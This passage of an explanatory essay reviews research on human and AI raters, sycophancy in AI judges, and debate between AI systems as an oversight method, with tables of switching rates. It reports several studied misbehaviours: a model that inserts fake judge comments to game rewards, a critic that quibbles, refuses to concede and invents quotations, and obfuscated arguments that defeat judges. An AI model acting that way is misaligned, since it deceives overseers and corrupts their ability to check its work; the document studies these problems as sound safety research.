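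Finding more flaws is useful only if the flaws are real and affect which answer is better. The largest increase was in minor criticisms. A critic that found small faults in every answer would lower all the ratings without helping anyone choose between A and B. Rewarding the critic whenever raters accepted its criticisms would also give it an incentive to exaggerate faults.

Opposing feedback can also improve what people write. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, asked 893 Americans to write notes adding context to political posts on social media. GPT-4 then argued against each note, supported it or restated it, and the writers revised their notes. Another 1,354 people rated the notes' helpfulness. Writers used less of the opposing feedback than of the supportive feedback, but the researchers conclude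 that opposing feedback improved the notes most when writers did use it.

The advantage of opposing feedback is uncertain. Among Democratic raters, its use was barely more strongly linked to improvement than the use of supportive feedback. At the average level of use in each group, the published model predicts no more improvement after opposing feedback than after supportive feedback. Nobody checked whether the notes were true, so even a clear improvement in helpfulness would not show that writers had corrected their errors. The experiment is better evidence that people can use an objection in ways other than accepting or rejecting it, since one writer kept the original position but improved the note's wording.

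### AI raters

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters, which would avoid the problem if models judged arguments only by their quality. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this in *Challenging the Evaluator* with eight language models and multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. A model saw the opposing argument either as a user's reply to its own answer or side by side with that answer, with both to be judged. In another condition, the user said what the answer should be without giving an argument. The table shows averages across the eight models.

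| How the opposing answer appeared | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arguments side by side | 56% | 31% | 1.8 |
| Opposing argument as a follow-up | 66% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Follow-up with no argument | 93% | 76% | 1.2 |

All but one of the models yielded to the argument more often when it came as a follow-up than when it was shown side by side. The confident statement without reasons changed the most answers and had the lowest ratio. All three formats raised accuracy, but only because the researchers had chosen cases in which about half of the first answers were right. If 90% had been right, none of these ratios would have been nearly high enough to raise it.

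These are 2025 models, but newer evidence suggests that being asked again still affects AI raters. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the question "Are you sure?" alone changed 4% to 11% of answers. AI raters may also lose track of their own verdicts. Wu found that models missed more than half of the swaps between their chosen answer and the rejected one when the conversation no longer included their earlier reasoning. Developers who use AI raters should therefore show them both arguments together, in a new conversation, and keep a record of their first verdicts.

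### Collecting both verdicts

The following procedure would let a developer measure what a switch means before using it for training:

1. The rater compares A and B without an explanation, then records a verdict and a level of confidence.
2. A random draw determines whether the rater reads an argument for A, an argument for B or no argument. The same model writes both arguments with the same instructions, and the draw ignores the rater's verdict.
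3. The rater gives a second verdict.
4. Some of the questions have known answers from a source independent of the system, such as a full set of tests for a program. Raters can't tell which questions these are.
5. The developer stores both verdicts, the argument and the version of the model that wrote it, and repeats the measurement with every new version.

Raters should know that the side they hear was chosen at random. Otherwise, they may reasonably treat the side the system argues for as evidence, and the experiment will measure their trust in the system along with their response to the argument.

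The questions with known answers give the likelihood ratio, and the raters who read no argument show how many people would have switched anyway. The developer can repeat the measurement to see whether the ratio falls as training continues. The developer can then estimate how likely each verdict is to be right on similar questions without known answers, and record that probability.

Estimating the ratio precisely takes a lot of data. Suppose 400 raters read an argument against their verdict on a question with a known answer, and 280 of them were right at first. If 60% of the wrong raters and 20% of the right ones switch, the estimated ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3 to 4.0. When 70% of raters are right at first, the second verdict is the better one to record after a switch only if the ratio is above 2.33. The interval extends slightly below that, so even this much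 data doesn't quite settle which verdict to record. Half of the arguments will support the rater's own verdict, so collecting this data takes about 800 judgments with arguments, plus the judgments without them.

Known answers are worth obtaining partly because the usual checks can miss bad labels. When Wu deliberately corrupted the labels used to train reward models, it took between a sixth and a third of them being wrong to halve the reward signal, yet the standard measure of accuracy hardly changed. Known answers also let the developer reward an explanation for moving a rater towards the right answer and penalise it for moving one away, instead of rewarding agreement. This removes the incentive to mislead raters on those questions, although a system might still behave differently on questions it could recognise as uncheckable.

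### Questions of taste and value

When raters compare two condolence letters, the procedure can measure how easily an argument changes their preferences, but it can't show which preference was wrong. If 60% of raters switch whichever letter the argument favors, their verdicts depend heavily on what they read last, whereas a 5% switch rate means that most raters hold their preferences firmly.

First verdicts on such questions may also be less meaningful than they look. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data they examined, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who switches after reading an explanation may therefore have had no settled preference to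 begin with. Asking the same question again a week later, without an argument, would help identify such cases.

Which verdict to record depends on why the developer asked the raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). They can extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about a fact or the community's views, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Raters who extend the designers' judgments should give the verdict the designers would have given, so if two verdicts conflict, the designers can settle the conflict themselves. If the developer wants to know what the public thinks now, first verdicts from a representative group are the natural choice, because the public has not read the explanation.

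Showing raters explanations is harder to justify when they have the authority to decide how a system should behave, because the developer should not let that system argue for one side just before they decide. But representatives usually hear arguments before they vote, and a judgment raters make after a fair hearing of both sides may be more their own than a first reaction. The developer can use switching rates to check whether the hearing favoured one side's advocate, but still has to decide whether to count raters' immediate or considered views.

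## Whether debate before a judge corrects errors

A rater who reads one AI system's explanation has to find its mistakes alone. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to look for them, because the second system wins if the judge rejects the first system's answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Their proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

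In one example, two systems advise a person on where to go on holiday, one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person hears only the line of argument that both systems think will decide the matter, rather than every consideration about either place, and a system with no good reply loses.

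Debate could let people judge answers they couldn't check themselves. Suppose one system claims there are 78,600 prime numbers up to one million. The correct number is 78,498, but the judge has no time to count. An opposing system asks how many there are in each half of the range. If the two answers add up to 78,600, at least one is false, and the opponent says which. The first system must then split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the two systems disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

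Debate should therefore give a judge whose first answer is wrong the best reason to change it, which raises the rate of corrective changes. It should also show a judge whose first answer is right the flaws in the case for changing it, which lowers the rate of misleading changes. But debaters also attack true claims. If attacks worked equally well against true and false claims, both rates would fall in the same proportion and the likelihood ratio would not change.

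### Hidden flaws and biased judges

The prime-counting method works because the opponent can always identify the wrong half. Suppose instead an argument has 1,000 steps and one contains an error that neither system can locate. The honest system may have found that the conclusion is false, perhaps by solving the problem another way, but if it has to challenge a single step, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the flawed one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an obfuscated argument and notes that the opponent can do no better than guess.

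A debater may fail to find flaws in an opponent's argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano drew attention to this problem in 2020, after running debates between people on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. It undermines an important part of the original debate proposal, which, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains, treated one side's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other side's position. That failure proves much less if debaters often miss flaws.

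Debate can also fail because of the judge's biases. Irving and colleagues worry that if a system opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, no reply may change the judge's mind. A judge may also have biases unrelated to the subject. If the judge takes length as a sign of care, both systems will learn to write more, and the longer argument may win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats the question of when a compelling lie can defeat the correct answer as open.

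Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If, at the end of the debate, the judge still switches to the side of whoever spoke last, the debate has not settled the question.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Irving and colleagues first tested debate with a program that classified handwritten digits from six pixels each. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest player had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player could win with any wrong digit.

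Most early experiments with language kept this difference in information. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design, in which debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read, and can show the judge verified quotations from it. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' answers. Michael and colleagues used longer debates in 2023, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) did get good results with AI debaters, and found that making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate.

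When judges could see everything the debaters could, the results were weaker, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. A verified quotation gives the judge a new fact that cannot be false, so a judge who relies on one has little reasoning to assess. Raters have no guarantee that an AI system's description is true when they can't look at what it describes.

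### Five hundred people and ten unfamiliar topics

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The 507 participants each took part in one of five protocols. One was a consultancy session, and another was reading a debate. The other three added a step after reading the debate: answering a related question, discussing it with other people, or discussing it with two AI systems.

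Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly at the speed of sound. They then chose between two specific statements, here that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second statement, which is false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each defending one of the specific statements for three turns. The copies had no information about what the participant believed and were instructed not to concede.

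Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant gain. Among people in consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. The table shows the number of people, calculated from the published percentages.

| Protocol and background belief | Right before | Right afterwards | Corrective changes | Misleading changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
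| Debate, correct belief | 29 of 47 | 33 of 47 | 6 of 18 | 2 of 29 |
| Debate, incorrect belief | 9 of 45 | 20 of 45 | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 29 of 48 | 28 of 48 | 10 of 19 | 11 of 29 |
| Consultancy, incorrect belief | 12 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 |

Debate raised accuracy by 24 percentage points among people with an incorrect background belief and by 9 points among the others. About a third of the wrong answers changed in each group, but the first group had twice as many, so its larger gain doesn't mean that debate was better at correcting it. Even after the debate, that group was right only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The groups were small, and neither gain was statistically significant by itself after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

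Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. But they compared accuracy before and after each protocol, and report no direct comparison of the two protocols for human judges. The debate group's final accuracy was only 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Its change in accuracy was 19 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 2 to 36, but the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more errors to correct.

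The two protocols differ more clearly in misleading changes. Of the people who had been right, 4 of 38 gave up their answers after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after consultancy. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Having an opponent may not explain all of it, because people in consultancy exchanged messages with the AI system, while people in the debate group read a finished transcript.

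### What the opponent changes

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate directly with consultancy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about it were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued for one randomly chosen side in consultancy and for both sides in debate. In both protocols, it could cite sources and judges could ask questions.

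Judges were right in 70.1% of sessions after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, a significant difference. The gap was 15 points among people with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics, which could be due to chance. All 896 sessions came from the same 68 people, so simple tests may make the overall difference look more certain than it is.

The next table gives the rates behind these results and those of Carro and colleagues, calculated from the published figures.

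| Experiment and protocol | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% | 3.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | 0.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% | 1.5 |

People did not correct more of their errors with debate than with consultancy in either experiment. Debate had the better ratio because people kept more of their right answers.

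The consultancy rates include sessions in which the consultant agreed with the judge. When the consultant disagreed, judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment gave up 75% of their wrong answers and 51% of their right ones. With debate, the rates were 45% and 15%. Debate therefore made judges less likely to change their minds in both cases, but the drop was proportionally much larger for right answers. This is what we would expect if false claims are easier to refute than true ones. The lower rate for wrong answers also means that the opponent prevented some corrections. A judge who was wrong would have done better to hear the truthful system alone, but nobody can arrange that without already knowing which system is truthful.

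A ratio of 3 raises accuracy only if fewer than 75% of judges start out right. These judges started at 41% and 63%. Debate could still make judges less accurate on questions they already answer well, unless the ratio is higher on those questions.

### Related questions and confidence

Someone who has learned why an answer is wrong should do better on related questions too. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They answered the new question correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the question they had answered before the debate.

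The experiment does not establish whether the benefit transferred. The researchers suggest that it did, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% in the ordinary debate group. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, and 58.4% is not reliably above guessing. The question before the debate also differed from the one after it, and no group answered the second question without reading a debate.

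Even clear transfer would not prove a correction, because people can apply a false general claim to new questions, as the quiz contestant did with prime numbers. Researchers would have to compare how often transfer follows corrective changes with how often it follows misleading ones.

Confidence after a debate was a moderately good guide to accuracy. Across the groups that read a debate and answered the same question again, 61% of people were right. Accuracy was 74% among those who were at least 75% confident. It was 75% among those who were at least 85% confident, but only 28% of people were that confident.

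A rise in confidence is a worse guide. Average confidence rose by 16 points in consultancy, where judges heard one adviser and accuracy fell slightly, and by 10 points in debate. Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

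### Panels of judges

Several judges together may make fewer mistakes than one. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted the majority's answer. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% afterwards. Giving more confident judges more weight raised these figures to 46% and 65%. When people talked to each other after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

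Majority voting magnifies the judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right 44% of the time, like the people who still had an incorrect background belief to overcome after the debate, the majority is right only 41% of the time.

Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, whose 2026 paper Carro and colleagues discuss, show that systematic errors in judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a varied jury may reduce this risk. They also stress the worst case. If judges catch 99 of every 100 false claims, they will look reliable in an experiment where researchers choose the claims, but a system that benefits from winning can search for the one they miss. Carro and colleagues' experiment tested only the average case, because its debaters had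 to defend fixed statements.

### Weaker AI judges

Developers would like AI judges to settle most debates, since people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models, chosen to be weaker than the debaters, and got mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, as it gave up 13 of its 30 wrong answers and only 2 of its 168 right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up 5 of 28 wrong answers and 17 of 162 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. It was 1.7 times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. That ratio would have been enough to keep the human judges' accuracy from falling, but a judge that starts out right 85% of the time needs a ratio of nearly 6.

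The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right 68% of the time when it read the true side's argument first and 27% when it read that argument second, so with such a judge, a debater would gain more from speaking first than from arguing for the true side.

The models started with higher accuracy than the human participants because they had already learned many of the facts. To study incorrect beliefs, the researchers assigned beliefs to some of the models. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards its assigned belief, whether correct or not, whereas consultancy pulled it away. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy when assigned an incorrect belief rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers instructed models to answer from the assigned perspective but also allowed them to revise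 it, so a model that kept a false belief may only have been following instructions.

In other tests, panels of AI judges with assigned beliefs discussed the debate. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who started with a correct belief gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while those who started with an incorrect belief adopted the right answer in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The researchers suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence for pressure to conform is stronger. Judges in the minority changed their answers three times as often as those in the majority (25% against 8%), and ten times as often when the panel had to agree (54% against 5%).

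Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, minorities who were right gave up the right answer in 11.1% of cases, while minorities who were wrong adopted the right answer in 27.8%. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges' instructions also gave them different demographic descriptions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the descriptions.

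### Training systems to win debates

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, so an opponent has to remain useful while both systems learn to exploit the judge. Until recently there was little evidence on whether it does. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, after an earlier attempt produced no significant gain.

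In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the comparison condition, the model earned rewards when the judge accepted its solutions. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's acceptance of the solutions fell. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

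Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak is more valuable than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

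The critic also learned to win without being right. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote at length and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Even then, it learned to quibble about the wording of problems, and by the end of training it rarely acknowledged that a solution was correct, contrary to its instructions. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will by default lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

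In a further test, the critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdicts or that its verdicts were too noisy. A critic that can detect an error may therefore still fail to correct the judge, and a 150-word limit leaves it little room to explain a subtle error.

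In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that training made solutions more accurate, while critics increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training. In both experiments, the system that wrote solutions became more accurate even though its critic was not always honest. This supports debate as a way to train better answers, but a judge who accepts a spurious objection to a correct solution still makes an error.

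Whether debate corrects errors depends largely on whether the judge checks what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues let a critic agree or disagree with another model's answer to a programming or logic problem, and compared the judge's verdicts with those in consultancy. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy and rejected right ones about as often. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken, and summarised its disagreement as testimony instead of testing it.

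Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and stronger models may simply do better at everything. But the explanation suggests an easy test to run before relying on debate, measuring whether the critic judges answers better than the judge does alone and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in these experiments, so one independent criticism may provide most of the benefit when the systems are not being trained.
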